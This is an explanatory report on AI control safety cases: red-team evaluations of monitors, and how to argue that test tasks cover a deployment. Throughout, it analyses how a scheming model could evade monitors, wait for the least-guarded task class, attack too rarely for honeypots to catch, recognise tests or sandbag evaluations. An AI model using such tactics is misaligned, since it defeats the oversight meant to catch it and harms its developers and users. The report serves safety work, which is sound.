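# Arguing that red-team tests cover the deployment in AI control safety cases

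## Control safety cases and the step from test tasks to real tasks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear plants and makers of aircraft have long written them, and AI developers have begun to. A control safety case covers an AI model that its developer cannot fully trust. The developer assumes that the model may be trying to cause harm, and argues that the safeguards around it (the monitoring, the access limits and the human checks) would stop it. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which a team of people attacks those safeguards. The team can try only some attacks on some tasks. The model will do other tasks once deployed, so the developer must also argue that the test results hold for those tasks.

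### What a safety case contains

The usual definition of a safety case comes from a British defence standard, which AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites in its plans for safety case research. As worded in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the definition requires the argument to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for safety in a given application and operating environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives state what "safe enough" means, for example a limit of one in ten million per year on the chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The arguments are the claims that together imply the objectives are met. The evidence supports those claims, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds.

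In a safety case, the developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The argument must also reach a conclusion about outcomes. Showing that the safeguards were tested with the best available methods is not enough, because that only describes a procedure.

Buhl and colleagues trace the safety case format to industries such as energy and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules made a system safe. They also report the criticism that a safety case can give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write and to review. There is little empirical evidence on whether the method works, although most practitioners think it does. The practice is new in AI. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" in September 2026, according to The Indian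 Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had introduced, alongside a safety review at each step from research to internal use to outside customers.

### The factor that a control case bounds

The risk that a model causes a catastrophe by pursuing goals its developer did not intend splits into two factors:

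$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{misaligned}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{misaligned})$$

This formula does not cover misuse by people or honest accidents, which need separate arguments. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) uses a more detailed version for scheming, defined as a model covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. It multiplies the probability that the model can scheme, the probability that it will scheme if it can, and the probability of an unacceptable outcome if it does. Balesni and colleagues offer this as a way to organise the reasoning, and they think any actual numbers would very likely be miscalibrated at present.

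Alignment work aims to lower P(misaligned), while control work aims to lower P(catastrophe | misaligned). Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* gives the main reason for working on control: a model may be producing any good behaviour a developer observes in order to look aligned, and no current technique can determine whether it is. A model's ability to get past a given set of safeguards is easier to measure, because a team can try to make the model succeed.

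In a control case, the developer therefore sets P(misaligned) to 1 rather than arguing that it is low, so any upper bound the tests support on the conditional risk is also an upper bound on the total risk. If the safeguards hold the conditional risk to 2%, the total is at most 2%. A reviewer who thinks there is a one in five chance of misalignment would put the total at most at 0.4%, but the case does not rely on that estimate.

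Developers of weaker models have been able to bound the same factor more simply, by showing that the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. Developers use control arguments when that is no longer true. Balesni and colleagues class these as a kind of inability argument that takes the safeguards into account.

### How a control evaluation works

In a control evaluation, a blue team designs safeguards and a red team attacks them, playing the part of a hostile model. In the procedure that Balesni and colleagues describe, a judge decides whether the attacks are fair and whether the results suffice.

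The developer first sorts its models into trusted and untrusted, counting those that are plausibly scheming as untrusted. In a later post on extending control evaluations, Redwood Research describes the traditional set-up, in which the red team replaces each untrusted model with an adversarial substitute that approximates its worst behaviour in deployment, and everyone treats the trusted models as reliable tools. The substitute is called the attack policy, a model or procedure that pursues a harmful goal while doing its assigned work. It is often the same underlying model, which the red team has prompted or fine-tuned to attack. The replacement is necessary because a hostile model might behave well during the test. Anthropic pointed to the same difficulty when it sketched safety cases for more capable models, noting that such a model could sabotage the tests developers would ordinarily use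 to measure it.

The red team then runs the attack policy on a set of test tasks with the safeguards on. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the policy reaches its harmful goal before anything stops it. Redwood Research recommends counting a caught attempt as a win for the defenders, because the developer can then shut the model down and has strong grounds to do so.

Balesni and colleagues work through an invented case in which an agent inside an AI company builds training datasets for other models and might poison them. In their simulation, the attack works about half the time with no safeguards. After several rounds of red-teaming and repair, the success rate falls to about 0.75% per attempt, but the agent might make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, is caught with probability *c*, and otherwise fails unnoticed, and the first catch ends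 the deployment, then an agent that keeps trying has a probability *s*/(*s* + *c*) of ever succeeding. In the invented case the safeguards catch about 98.5% of attempts, which gives 0.76%, hardly more than the single-attempt figure. If a catch instead blocks only one action, the agent can try again thousands of times, and a low success rate per attempt does little to rule out an eventual success.

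### What has to hold outside the test

Three things have to be true before an attack success rate tells anyone much about deployment.

The same safeguards must be in force in the tests and in the deployment, and human reviewers must be as attentive. A reviewer who knows that a red-team exercise is under way may read more carefully than one who has gone months without seeing an incident. Balesni and colleagues list fading human vigilance among the ways safeguards decay, along with changes in the environment and theft of the model, which a thief could run without safeguards.

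The attack policies must be at least as capable as the real model at getting past the safeguards. If they are weaker, their failure is poor evidence that the real model would fail. Red teams have advantages, especially that they can fail, learn and try again, but Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that a red team is stronger than the model.

The test tasks must also represent the real ones. *Near and medium term AI control safety cases*, an essay written for an application to AISI, argues that the test setting must be no harder to attack than the real deployment, so that any AI able to beat the safeguards in deployment could also beat them in the test. A test may therefore be unrealistic in any way that helps the attacker.

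This last condition gets the least attention. Balesni and colleagues end their example with an outline in which two claims support the statement that the evaluation approximates the deployment environment: the attack policies approximate a real misaligned agent, and the safeguards work as well in deployment as they did in the test. The outline has no separate claim about tasks, although an earlier list of assumptions requires evaluations to be good proxies for realistic paths to harm. The omission matters little in their example because the agent does one kind of work and the evaluators simulate that work. A safety case for an agent that does many kinds of work needs a separate claim that the test tasks represent the real ones.

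In this report, the coverage claim is the statement in a safety case that results on the test tasks hold for the deployment domain. The deployment domain is the tasks, tools, permissions, data and working conditions that the agent will meet in real use. AISI's related request is that a control case specify the deployment environment, the control mechanisms and the limits on the red team, so that critics have something concrete to attack.

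Redwood Research's rough judgement is that if a control evaluation directly estimates a risk of catastrophe below 1% for scheming models, the actual risk is "probably more like 5% to 20%", because the evaluation itself may have failed. Nobody has measured that gap. If the judgement is even approximately right, most of the remaining risk lies in the assumptions around the test, and a developer who lowers the measured risk from 1% to 0.1% has reduced only the smaller part of the total.

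### A running example

Suppose a company plans to use an AI agent for coding and operations work. It expects to give the agent one million tasks over six months, about 5,500 a day. It sorts them into ten task classes, which are groups of tasks that give the agent similar access and opportunities for harm.

| Task class | Tasks in six months | Access the agent has |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Code changes | 300,000 | Write access to code, before human merge |
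| 2. Writing and running tests | 200,000 | Test environments |
| 3. Code review | 150,000 | Comments and approvals |
| 4. Documentation and internal search | 120,000 | Internal documents |
| 5. Data analysis | 100,000 | Read access to business data |
| 6. Build and release | 50,000 | Software on its way to live systems |
| 7. Incident diagnosis | 40,000 | Logs and some live systems |
| 8. Cloud configuration | 25,000 | Settings of live systems |
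| 9. Data migration and backup | 10,000 | Bulk copies of stored data |
| 10. Access management | 5,000 | Accounts, keys and permissions |

The volumes are deliberately uneven. The three largest classes make up 65% of the work, and access management makes up 0.5%. Suppose the attack success rate is 20% in access management and 0.75% in each of the other nine classes. The average over all million tasks is then about 0.85%, close to the figure the judge accepted in the dataset example. But a hostile agent that behaved perfectly until it received an access management task would have a 20% chance of succeeding on its first try. The agent might not know that the safeguards are weakest there, but a cautious developer would not want to rely on that.

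### Why attack strength and task choice depend on each other

An attack policy can be strong in one kind of work and weak in another, so it does not work to check the attack policies once, check the test tasks once, and combine the results.

Suppose the red team trained its policy mostly on programming, and the policy succeeds in 2% of attempts on code changes and 0.2% of attempts on access management. The real agent, if it were hostile, would succeed less often on code changes, at 0.5%, but more often on access management, at 4%, because it happens to be good at that work. Tests on code changes alone would then understate the risk in access management, where the true rate is twice the red team's rate on code and twenty times its rate on access management. A reviewer might still reasonably conclude that these tests err on the side of caution, because the red team's results make access management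 look ten times safer than code changes and nobody can observe the real agent's rates in advance.

The low attack success rate for access management could reflect strong safeguards or an unskilled attacker, and the rate alone cannot show which. Running the attack with the safeguards switched off, in a closed test environment, helps to separate the two. In the example of Balesni and colleagues, the attack worked half the time without safeguards, so the safeguards account for most of the fall to 0.75%. Had it worked only 1% of the time without them, the same 0.75% would be almost no evidence of strong safeguards. The attacker therefore has to be "at least as capable as the real model" in each class, and the evidence that one class is easier or harder to attack than another depends on the skill of the attackers who produced it.

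### Two claims that resemble the coverage claim

Evidence that the model is well behaved bears on P(misaligned), not on coverage, though people sometimes offer it as support for coverage. It typically comes from honeypots, which are staged situations that give the unmodified model a tempting chance to misbehave. Balesni and colleagues imagine a set of 1,000 in which the agent acts safely 99.9% of the time, and they add the result to their case as a separate line of support. The two kinds of argument are easy to confuse because a honeypot argument also assumes coverage, in that the staged situations must be diverse and representative of deployment. But a honeypot argument depends on the model's choices carrying over to deployment, whereas a control case depends on the safeguards' performance under attack carrying over, which can happen even if the model is thoroughly hostile.

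The other claim is that the model did not recognise the test. This matters a lot for honeypots, because a model that recognises one has a reason to behave. Balesni and colleagues point out that even for honeypots this claim is not enough. A model might believe the situation is real and still judge the opportunity too risky, or it might act on good opportunities only rarely, say once in 10,000. A set of 1,000 honeypots would have about a one in ten chance of exposing a model that acts this rarely. If one task in a hundred in the running example offered a good opportunity, the same model would be expected to act once in the six months.

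In a control evaluation, the red team has already set the attack policy to attack, so recognising the test should not stop it from attacking. Realistic tests can also fail to cover the deployment. A test on code changes, for example, can be indistinguishable from ordinary work and still leave access management untested. Recognition does matter in one case, when the red team builds the attack policy from the suspect model. That model might notice the test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The attack policy would then be weaker than the model it represents, and choosing better test tasks would not fix that.

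## Three ways to state the claim that tests cover the deployment

A developer can state the coverage claim in at least three ways, and each needs different evidence. An indistinguishability standard requires that the model cannot tell test situations from real ones. An at-least-as-easy standard requires that the tests give an attacker at least as good a chance of success as real work does, though they may look nothing like it. A representative-sample standard requires that the test tasks are a fair draw from the real tasks, so that test results estimate results across all of them.

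The choice became a public debate in 2024, when Roger Grosse published three safety case sketches on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. Readers debated them on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, under the title *Three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*. The control sketch relies on indistinguishability, and the main objection was that a control case needs something other than indistinguishability.

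### The coverage argument in Anthropic's sketch

Grosse writes from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer whose model might be deceptive, and all the evidence in the sketch is hypothetical. The developer first approves a short list of contexts in which the model may work. It classes a context as sensitive if the model could cause a catastrophe there or undermine the developer's safety reasoning. For internal use, the list covers four contexts: monitoring for harmful content, giving feedback on model outputs, generating code, and answering staff in a chat tool. All four count as sensitive because they could influence how the company builds AI. A second version adds a few uses by vetted customers, such as pharmaceutical research. In the broadest version, the developer opens the model to the public and treats all external use as a single sensitive context.

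Each sensitive context needs test situations, which come from "Simulation Procedure S", a placeholder for an automated method of generating situations that the model cannot distinguish from real ones. Grosse does not say how to build it. The procedure is meant to ensure that the model is never highly confident that a high-stakes situation in deployment is real. The sketch uses it for two kinds of evidence: a game in which a trained attacker tries to get past the monitor, and honeypots.

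To check the simulations, the developer collects real examples with the users' permission and trains a linear probe to distinguish them from simulated ones. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations and compares it with a threshold. The developer then measures how often the probe labels each kind of example as real. If the two rates are almost equal, the probe does little better than guessing. The sketch reports that the results are acceptable but doesn't give a threshold for acceptability.

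Grosse himself doubts that anyone could carry this out, because he thinks it is very difficult to produce realistic simulations of a sufficiently diverse set of situations. People cannot write them by hand, since one realistic context may be as long as a book, and generating them automatically is an unsolved research problem. One reader on the Alignment Forum thought that even this understated the difficulty for a model open to the public. A user might ask the model to proofread her unpublished graduate textbook on analytic number theory. Nobody would write such a book for a test, so the model could infer that the request is real. The sketch suggests having a smaller trusted model remove clues such as dates from the input, but that would not help here because the book itself is the clue.

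He also doubts what the probe proves. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can pick up any systematic difference between the two sets, including accidents of data collection that the model could never exploit. Its success therefore doesn't show that the model could recognise the tests. It can also fail when the model could recognise them, since the model may hold the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Asking the model to sort the examples without any training would understate what it can distinguish. A check in between, in which the model sees a few labelled examples, is hard to justify because nobody knows what the model has already learned. Its training data might include a blog post that lists the signs of a test.

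### Why indistinguishable tests can still miss the risk

Even a probe that worked exactly as intended could miss an omitted task class. In the running example, suppose the developer simulates nine of the ten task classes perfectly but leaves out access management, which makes up 0.5% of the work. The best possible classifier's two rates would then differ by only 0.5 percentage points, because the other 99.5% of real tasks look just like the tests. The simulations would pass, even though access management, where attacks succeed 20% of the time, was never tested. The sketch runs the check separately for each context, which would expose the omission if the contexts were narrow, but probably not if all external use were in one context.

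Much of what decides whether an attack succeeds is also invisible to the model. In the real deployment, human reviewers may have a backlog, or alerts may reach them an hour late. A test without those delays can look the same to the model as the deployment but be harder to attack.

A model that knows it will meet far more real tasks than test tasks can also be fairly sure that any given task is real, however good the simulation. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* suggests that a developer probably cannot test a model on as many inputs as it will meet in deployment, but can probably test it on 0.1% as many. In the running example, that means 1,000 tests against a million real tasks, so a model that knew these figures would put the chance that a task is real at 99.9%. If the developer spent all 1,000 tests on access management, the chance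 for a task of that class would fall to 83%, since 5,000 of the 6,000 such tasks would be real. Lowering it to 50% would take 5,000 access management tests.

The count matters most for honeypots. Imagine that the simulations are perfect and that a hostile model attacks at random, with probability *q* on each access management task. The chance that it behaves throughout 1,000 tests and then attacks at least once in 5,000 real tasks is

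$$(1-q)^{1000}\left[1-(1-q)^{5000}\right]$$

This probability is highest, at 58%, for a model that attacks about once in 2,800 tasks. To bring the maximum below 4%, the developer would need about 50,000 honeypots, ten for every real task. That may be feasible for a small class of work but, as one reader remarked, it is impractical if every programming task is an opportunity to attack.

### The objection and the replies

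Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research raised the main objection. He thinks a control evaluation of the kind in the sketch can use visibly fake situations, because the red team is getting the model to attack anyway. He does require the test situations to be "at least as easy to attack on as the real distribution". For example, they should contain as many good opportunities to attack and be about as confusing to the trusted model that monitors the work.

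Another commenter defended the sketch's criterion as a precaution, because a suspect model might sandbag when the red team uses it as the attacker. The commenter accepted that the criterion is unnecessary if the red team's elicitation (the prompting and training that bring out a model's full ability) is robust to sandbagging.

In reply, a commenter asked how the red team could get the model to attack without telling it that this is a control evaluation and that an attack is wanted. That instruction reveals the test, so the red team has to deal with sandbagging in some other way, however realistic the setting is. Another commenter agreed but did not know what Grosse would say. In the LessWrong discussion *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control*, a contributor reasons similarly that evaluators openly tell the model to pursue the harmful side task because control evaluations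 measure what it is able to do.

The rejoinder seems logically right, but it depends heavily on elicitation. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the kind it needs, in which the developer constructs a model that conservatively represents how the untrusted model might behave in deployment if it was sandbagging in the test. It is uncertain whether developers can do this reliably. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a blue team could not reliably tell those from the benign ones. This result is a reason to distrust any claim that a developer looked for sandbagging and found none. It does not refute the rejoinder, because a developer that trains every attack policy to full strength does not need to know which model was sandbagging. Redwood Research has also criticised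 the risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, for basing its claims about covert abilities on relatively weak experimental evidence.

Indistinguishability is still useful when the argument depends on how an untrusted model chooses to behave, as with honeypots or a safeguard that is itself an untrusted model. Such a safeguard might report staged attacks and let real ones through if it could tell them apart. For this case, one commenter suggested editing staged attacks into records of real work, which is easier than simulating the work from scratch.

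### "At least as easy" as an inequality

Shlegeris's condition is easier to check when it has a precise form. For task class *k*, let *T*<sub>k</sub> be the test tasks and *D*<sub>k</sub> the tasks of that class in the deployment. Let *p*(*a*, *X*) be the rate at which attacker *a* succeeds on tasks *X* with the safeguards on. The claim is then

$$p(a, T_k) \ge p(a, D_k) \quad \text{for every task class } k$$

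The inequality is one-sided, so the tests may overstate the risk by any amount but must not understate it. It must hold in each class separately, because a hostile agent can wait for the class where it has the best chance.

It also matters which attacker the inequality is about. The developer wants to bound *p*(*m*, *D*<sub>k</sub>), the rate at which the real model *m* would succeed in deployment if it were hostile, and it has measured only *p*(*a*, *T*<sub>k</sub>), the rate of the attack policy on the test tasks. There are two ways to get from one to the other:

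$$p(m, D_k) \le p(m, T_k) \le p(a, T_k)$$

$$p(m, D_k) \le p(a, D_k) \le p(a, T_k)$$

In the upper chain, the test tasks are at least as easy as the real tasks for the real model, and the attack policy is at least as strong as the real model on the test tasks. In the lower chain, the attack policy is at least as strong as the real model on the real tasks, and the test tasks are at least as easy as the real tasks for the attack policy. Either chain is enough, but a developer can't combine one link from each.

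The earlier example of mismatched skills, in which the developer uses tests on code changes to cover access management, shows how that goes wrong. The red team is stronger than the real agent on the test tasks (2% against 0.5%), and the test tasks are easier than the real ones for the red team (2% against 0.2%). Both statements are true, but the real risk in access management is 4%, twice the upper bound they seem to establish. One statement comes from the upper chain and the other from the lower chain, and the link needed to complete each chain is false.

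Averages within a class can also mislead. Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time on 250 of the 25,000 cloud configuration tasks and 0.1% of the time on the rest. The class average is about 0.3%, so a test set in which every task gives the attacker a 0.5% chance would satisfy the inequality on average. But an agent that waited for one of the 250 tasks would succeed at forty times the rate in the tests. This is presumably why Shlegeris asks for as many good opportunities in the tests as in the real distribution. The inequality should hold for the tasks an attacker would pick, not just on average over the class.

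### Supporting the inequality when the deployment rate is unknown

Nobody knows the right-hand side of the inequality, which is the success rate on the live system. The red team doesn't attack that system, and a developer that knew the rate wouldn't need a coverage claim. Any support for the inequality has to be indirect.

One method is to build the test so that the inequality must hold. The developer starts from a real task and changes it only in ways that cannot hurt the attacker, such as granting broader permissions, allowing more attempts or revealing how the safeguards work. If every attack possible on the real task is still possible in the test, and is no more likely to be caught, then the test is at least as easy for the attacker, whatever the two rates are. This is the most convincing evidence available, but it covers only the tasks the developer started from. Also, few changes purely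 favour the attacker. For example, shortening a task to make it cheaper to run may also make it easier to monitor.

The other method is to compare features of the test tasks and the real tasks that the developer can observe while nobody is attacking:

- the permissions and data that the agent can reach, according to access records
- the number of good openings per thousand tasks, in the judgement of reviewers who do not know which tasks are tests
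- the length and complexity of the ordinary work
- the share of harmless work that the monitor flags
- the time a human spends on each flagged item, and the delay before they see it

The share of harmless tasks that the monitor flags directly measures how confusing the tasks are to it. Suppose the monitor flags 0.5% of harmless access management tasks in the test set and 3% in a pilot deployment. Over 5,000 tasks, that is 25 false alarms against 150. The developer must either give its reviewers six times as many alarms to read or make the monitor less sensitive, which will cause it to miss more attacks. This is good reason to think that the real tasks are easier to attack than the test tasks, even though no one has run an attack.

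Comparisons like this are better at refuting a coverage claim than at establishing one. If the two sets match on all five features, they may still differ on a sixth that nobody measured. A feature also matters only if it predicts whether attacks succeed, which the red team can check on its own test tasks. If attacks do no better on long tasks than on short ones, showing that the test tasks are as long as the real ones does little to support the coverage claim.

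Some developers may prefer to rely on the red team's assumptions already favouring the attacker. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* lists several that are common in control research: the AI always tries to subvert the safeguards, plans without leaving readable traces, coordinates all its copies, and knows exactly which safeguards are in use. A real model would probably fall short of this, which leaves some room for error in the choice of tasks. How much room is unclear, and it does not cover every kind of error. For example, if the model has permissions in deployment that it lacks in the test, the red team cannot use them, however well it knows the safeguards.

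### Representative samples, and three proposals compared

If the developer draws test tasks at random from the real ones, it doesn't need to argue about whether the test tasks are easier to attack. The attack success rate on the sample estimates the rate across all the real tasks, and ordinary statistics give the margin of error. This estimate may be too high or too low, whereas an estimate from tests built to be at least as easy to attack as the real tasks should only be too high.

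Because the deployment has not happened yet, the developer can sample only from existing work, such as tasks that employees or an earlier model have done, and must assume that the new agent's tasks will be similar. A proportional sample also contains few tasks from rare classes. In the running example, a sample of 1,000 tasks would include about five from access management. Even if the red team's true success rate on those tasks were 20%, it would have a one in three chance of failing on all five.

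Balesni and colleagues seem closest to this standard, since they ask for an evaluation that "approximates" the deployment environment. But that wording doesn't specify in which direction the test may differ from the deployment, so a reviewer could not tell whether a test slightly harder to attack is acceptable, even though it would understate the risk. The wording may be good enough for their example, but with ten task classes, small errors could all fall in the class that an attacker would choose.

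The essay on near- and medium-term control safety cases does give a direction, since it requires the test setting to be no harder to attack than the deployment. But the condition applies to the setting as a whole, and it concerns whether an AI can beat the safeguards, not how often. The real agent in the example above can beat them both on code changes and in access management, so tests on code changes would not clearly violate the condition, even though the agent's success rate in those tests would be eight times lower than in access management.

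In the talk *AI Control Safety Cases*, AISI's Tomek Korbak describes a proposal that combines two of the standards. The developer measures how often the red team wins in a small proxy deployment, extrapolates to the size of the real one, and claims that the result is an upper bound on the risk. The extrapolation treats the proxy tasks as a representative sample, while the upper bound requires them to be at least as easy to attack as the real tasks. If they are only half as easy to attack, the extrapolated figure will be too low however carefully the developer scales it. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*, on a paper written with AISI, explains that the red team's models also try to cause "proxy bad outcomes" in place of real ones. These must be at least as easy to cause as the real outcomes. For example, if the red team's goal is to copy a planted file, that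 must be no harder than copying the data the developer is worried about.

The at-least-as-easy standard, stated separately for each task class, best fits the control part of a safety case. It requires no more realism than the bound needs, and it makes clear which direction of error is dangerous. A developer may still want random samples of real tasks as evidence that the standard is met, particularly in the large classes where samples are easy to collect. It may also want any honeypots it uses to be indistinguishable from real situations.

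| Standard | What it supports | Evidence it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable to the model | Conclusions about how an untrusted model will choose to behave, as in honeypots | Simulations of every sensitive context; a check that the model cannot separate them from real work; enough tests relative to real tasks | The simulations omit rare tasks; the model infers from the numbers that a task is real; the safeguards differ in ways the model cannot see |
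| At least as easy to attack | An upper bound on attack success in each task class | Tests built from real tasks with changes that only help the attacker; comparisons of features that predict attack success | A change helps the defenders unnoticed; the inequality holds for the red team but not for the real model; the average hides a few very good openings |
| Representative sample | An estimate of the average success rate, with a margin of error | Random draws from a record of real tasks; reason to think future tasks will be similar | The work changes after release; rare classes hardly appear; a hostile agent chooses its moment, so the average understates the risk |

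## Describing and limiting the tasks the agent will be given

The at-least-as-easy standard applies to each task class separately, so a developer must write down the classes, what the agent can do in each, and which safeguards are in force before using it. Reviewers need the same description after release to check whether the agent is still doing the work the tests covered.

### A safety case with no defined deployment

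In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind reasoned that to do so, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning a basic grasp of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini did not have both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers break a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, then search for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine a claim. The case succeeds only if no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

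Several of the findings concern scope. The top-level claim is about "AI model X in deployment Y", and the reviewers could not determine exactly what X or Y referred to. X might be the language model alone, or the model together with its memory, tools, monitors and human overseers. DeepMind did not publish a system model describing these parts and how they interact. It also did not state how independently the model would work, how many copies would run, or what they could access.

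The case describes Y only as "internal deployment". Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and a large cloud business. The reviewers could not tell whether the deployment covered the whole company or only the AI laboratory, which teams would use the model, or who would oversee it.

The case also lacks a usable expiry condition. It extends to "immediate successors" of the model within four months, but DeepMind did not tie that limit to anything measurable. The reviewers thought this a fundamental weakness, because the case relies on the model lacking some abilities that developers are actively trying to improve. A model is a better product if it has these abilities, which include planning well and understanding its situation.

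These findings should be discounted somewhat. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and worked from published documents, so the company may have a system model they did not see. They also could not tell whether the case had supported a release decision or was a research exercise, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision. They consider the gaps typical of the field. A research exercise can leave the deployment vague without much harm, but nobody could use such a case to decide whether a particular team may give the model a particular job.

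The reviewed case is an inability argument, although the reviewers noted that its reliance on human oversight made it look partly like a control argument. A control argument needs a precise description of the deployment because its safeguards exist only in particular places, whereas an inability argument can do without one if the model could not do the harm anywhere. Even so, this inability argument depended on the setting, because the surrounding system can supply knowledge and access that the model lacks. The reviewers built their own system model with eleven components, of which DeepMind's evaluations had tested only the language model.

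### What to write down

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state which teams have access, which tasks and levels of autonomy they permit, what tools and networks the system can reach, how oversight and escalation work, and how far the deployment is isolated from other systems. A control safety case needs these facts for each task class. In the running example, the entries for two classes might look like this:

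| What to record | Incident diagnosis (class 7) | Access management (class 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | Read logs; restart named services | Create accounts; grant and remove permissions |
| Data within reach | Logs, some with customer details | Directory of staff and service accounts |
| Codebases and services | 40 live services | The sign-in system that all services use |
| Longest run without a human | Two hours | Ten minutes |
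| Who assigns tasks | On-call engineers and an automatic alert system | IT staff, through a request form |
| Other agents present | A coding agent that acts on its findings | None |
| Safeguards | Monitor on every action; a person reads flagged actions within an hour | Monitor on every action; a person approves each change before it takes effect |

Each entry should be specific enough that a reviewer could prove it wrong. A reviewer can compare a list of named services with the access records, but "works on cloud systems" is too vague to check. The entries should also describe what the agent is able to do, not only what its users expect to ask of it. If the agent's account can delete a database, the description should include deleting databases, even if nobody plans to request it.

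The length of unattended work matters because a longer run gives an attacker more steps and more information before a person checks the work. Tests that stop after twenty minutes are therefore weak evidence about two-hour runs. The source of the tasks also matters, because when an alert system assigns work, no person has read the request before the agent starts.

Other agents can make a set of accurate entries misleading. Barrett and colleagues point out that many copies of a model, each with limited privileges, may together hold close to administrator rights over a whole network. It is unclear whether the copies could coordinate well enough to use those rights. Still, a developer should combine the permissions of all agents that can communicate and check whether together they allow something that no single entry does.

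Safeguards need their own row because they often vary within what looks like one class. If a person approves access changes during office hours but reviews night-time requests only the next morning, the developer has two classes. It could treat them as one, but would then have to run the tests under the night-time arrangement.

### Sorting tasks by what could go wrong

A code change to the program that approves every release can allow far more harm than a code change to an internal dashboard. Sorting tasks by subject is convenient because companies already organise their staff and software that way, but it would put both changes in the same category.

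On 1 August 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Barrett and colleagues cite the incident against DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. The damage came from access to a privileged route into live operations and the failure of ordinary controls, and nobody at the firm was hiding anything. The deployment was routine software work by subject, but its opportunity for harm places it in build and release (class 6 in the running example).

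Safety engineers follow a standard process that leads to this kind of sorting and produces the safety argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety management always begins with scoping the system and its context and identifying hazards (potential sources of harm) and hazardous events (events that can cause harm). Engineers then assess and control the risks, decide how much risk is acceptable, and record all this.

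They complain that developers mostly write AI safety cases at the end of development. A developer tests a finished model, finds no serious problem, and argues that the model is safe to release. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and passing its tests is one part of the safety argument. This suggests that the hazard analysis for an AI agent should start while the company can still change the agent's permissions, and that someone should keep it up to date until the agent is withdrawn.

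Feakins, Habli and Morgan base their case study on two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real goals, and a model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction. Both are too broad to determine which tasks belong together, so a developer has to define them more specifically.

In the running example, one hazardous event is customer records leaving the company. The developer asks what kinds of action could lead to it, and then which task classes permit those actions. Data migration (class 9) does because it involves bulk copies, and so do access management and cloud configuration. For data analysis (class 5), the risk depends on how much the agent can read. If it can read only a few hundred records per task, there is little opportunity for this harm, but if it can read everything, an analysis task is about as dangerous as a migration task, regardless of how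 similar their subjects are. Starting from the hazard therefore leads the developer to record the limit on how much data a task can read, which a description organised by subject would probably leave out.

A workable rule is to put two tasks in the same class when they could lead to the same hazardous events, using similar permissions and getting past the same safeguards. Applied strictly, the rule could produce hundreds of classes, each needing its own tests. If there are too few classes, averaging within a class hides its most dangerous tasks. There is no formula for the right number, and the ten classes in the running example are a compromise.

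The analysis can also miss hazards that the people doing it don't think of. Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to write their own list of routes to harm before reading the developer's, and then compare the two. A hazard that appears only on the reviewers' list may mean that a class boundary is in the wrong place.

### The operational design domain in automated driving

Makers of self-driving vehicles have faced a similar problem for years, and they address it by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions within which an automated driving system is designed to function. The standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets requirements for a hierarchical list of operating conditions and a format for defining an ODD with it. The conditions include static attributes, such as the type of road, and dynamic ones, such as rain or traffic.

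Task classes also have both static and dynamic attributes. Permissions and services are fairly static, while the reviewers' backlog changes from hour to hour. Developers are more likely to forget the dynamic attributes because they don't appear in any access policy.

Describing these attributes doesn't verify them, and the ISO standard leaves out both the basic test procedures for them and the requirements for monitoring them. Regulators have begun to fill that gap. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles include parameters for the relevant traffic scenarios and criteria for judging whether a manufacturer's safety concept deals with them.

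On 24 June 2026, twelve parties, including China, the EU and the United States, established a United Nations global technical regulation on automated driving by consensus vote, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that under the draft, a manufacturer describes its operational design domain (ODD) and uses a safety case to show that it has validated the system for that scope. The draft sets no single performance figure that every vehicle must reach. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also relies on a safety case.

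A parallel UN regulation on vehicle approval is still pending. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July, and under its notice the regulation will count as adopted unless objections stop it within six months. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* interprets the regulation as requiring manufacturers to prove that their test scenarios cover the ODD, with a documented method, metrics and targets. On that reading, miles driven are not evidence. Foretellix sells scenario-testing software, so it has an interest in a strict reading, but the reasoning is sound because a million miles on dry motorways reveal almost nothing about driving in snow on country roads.

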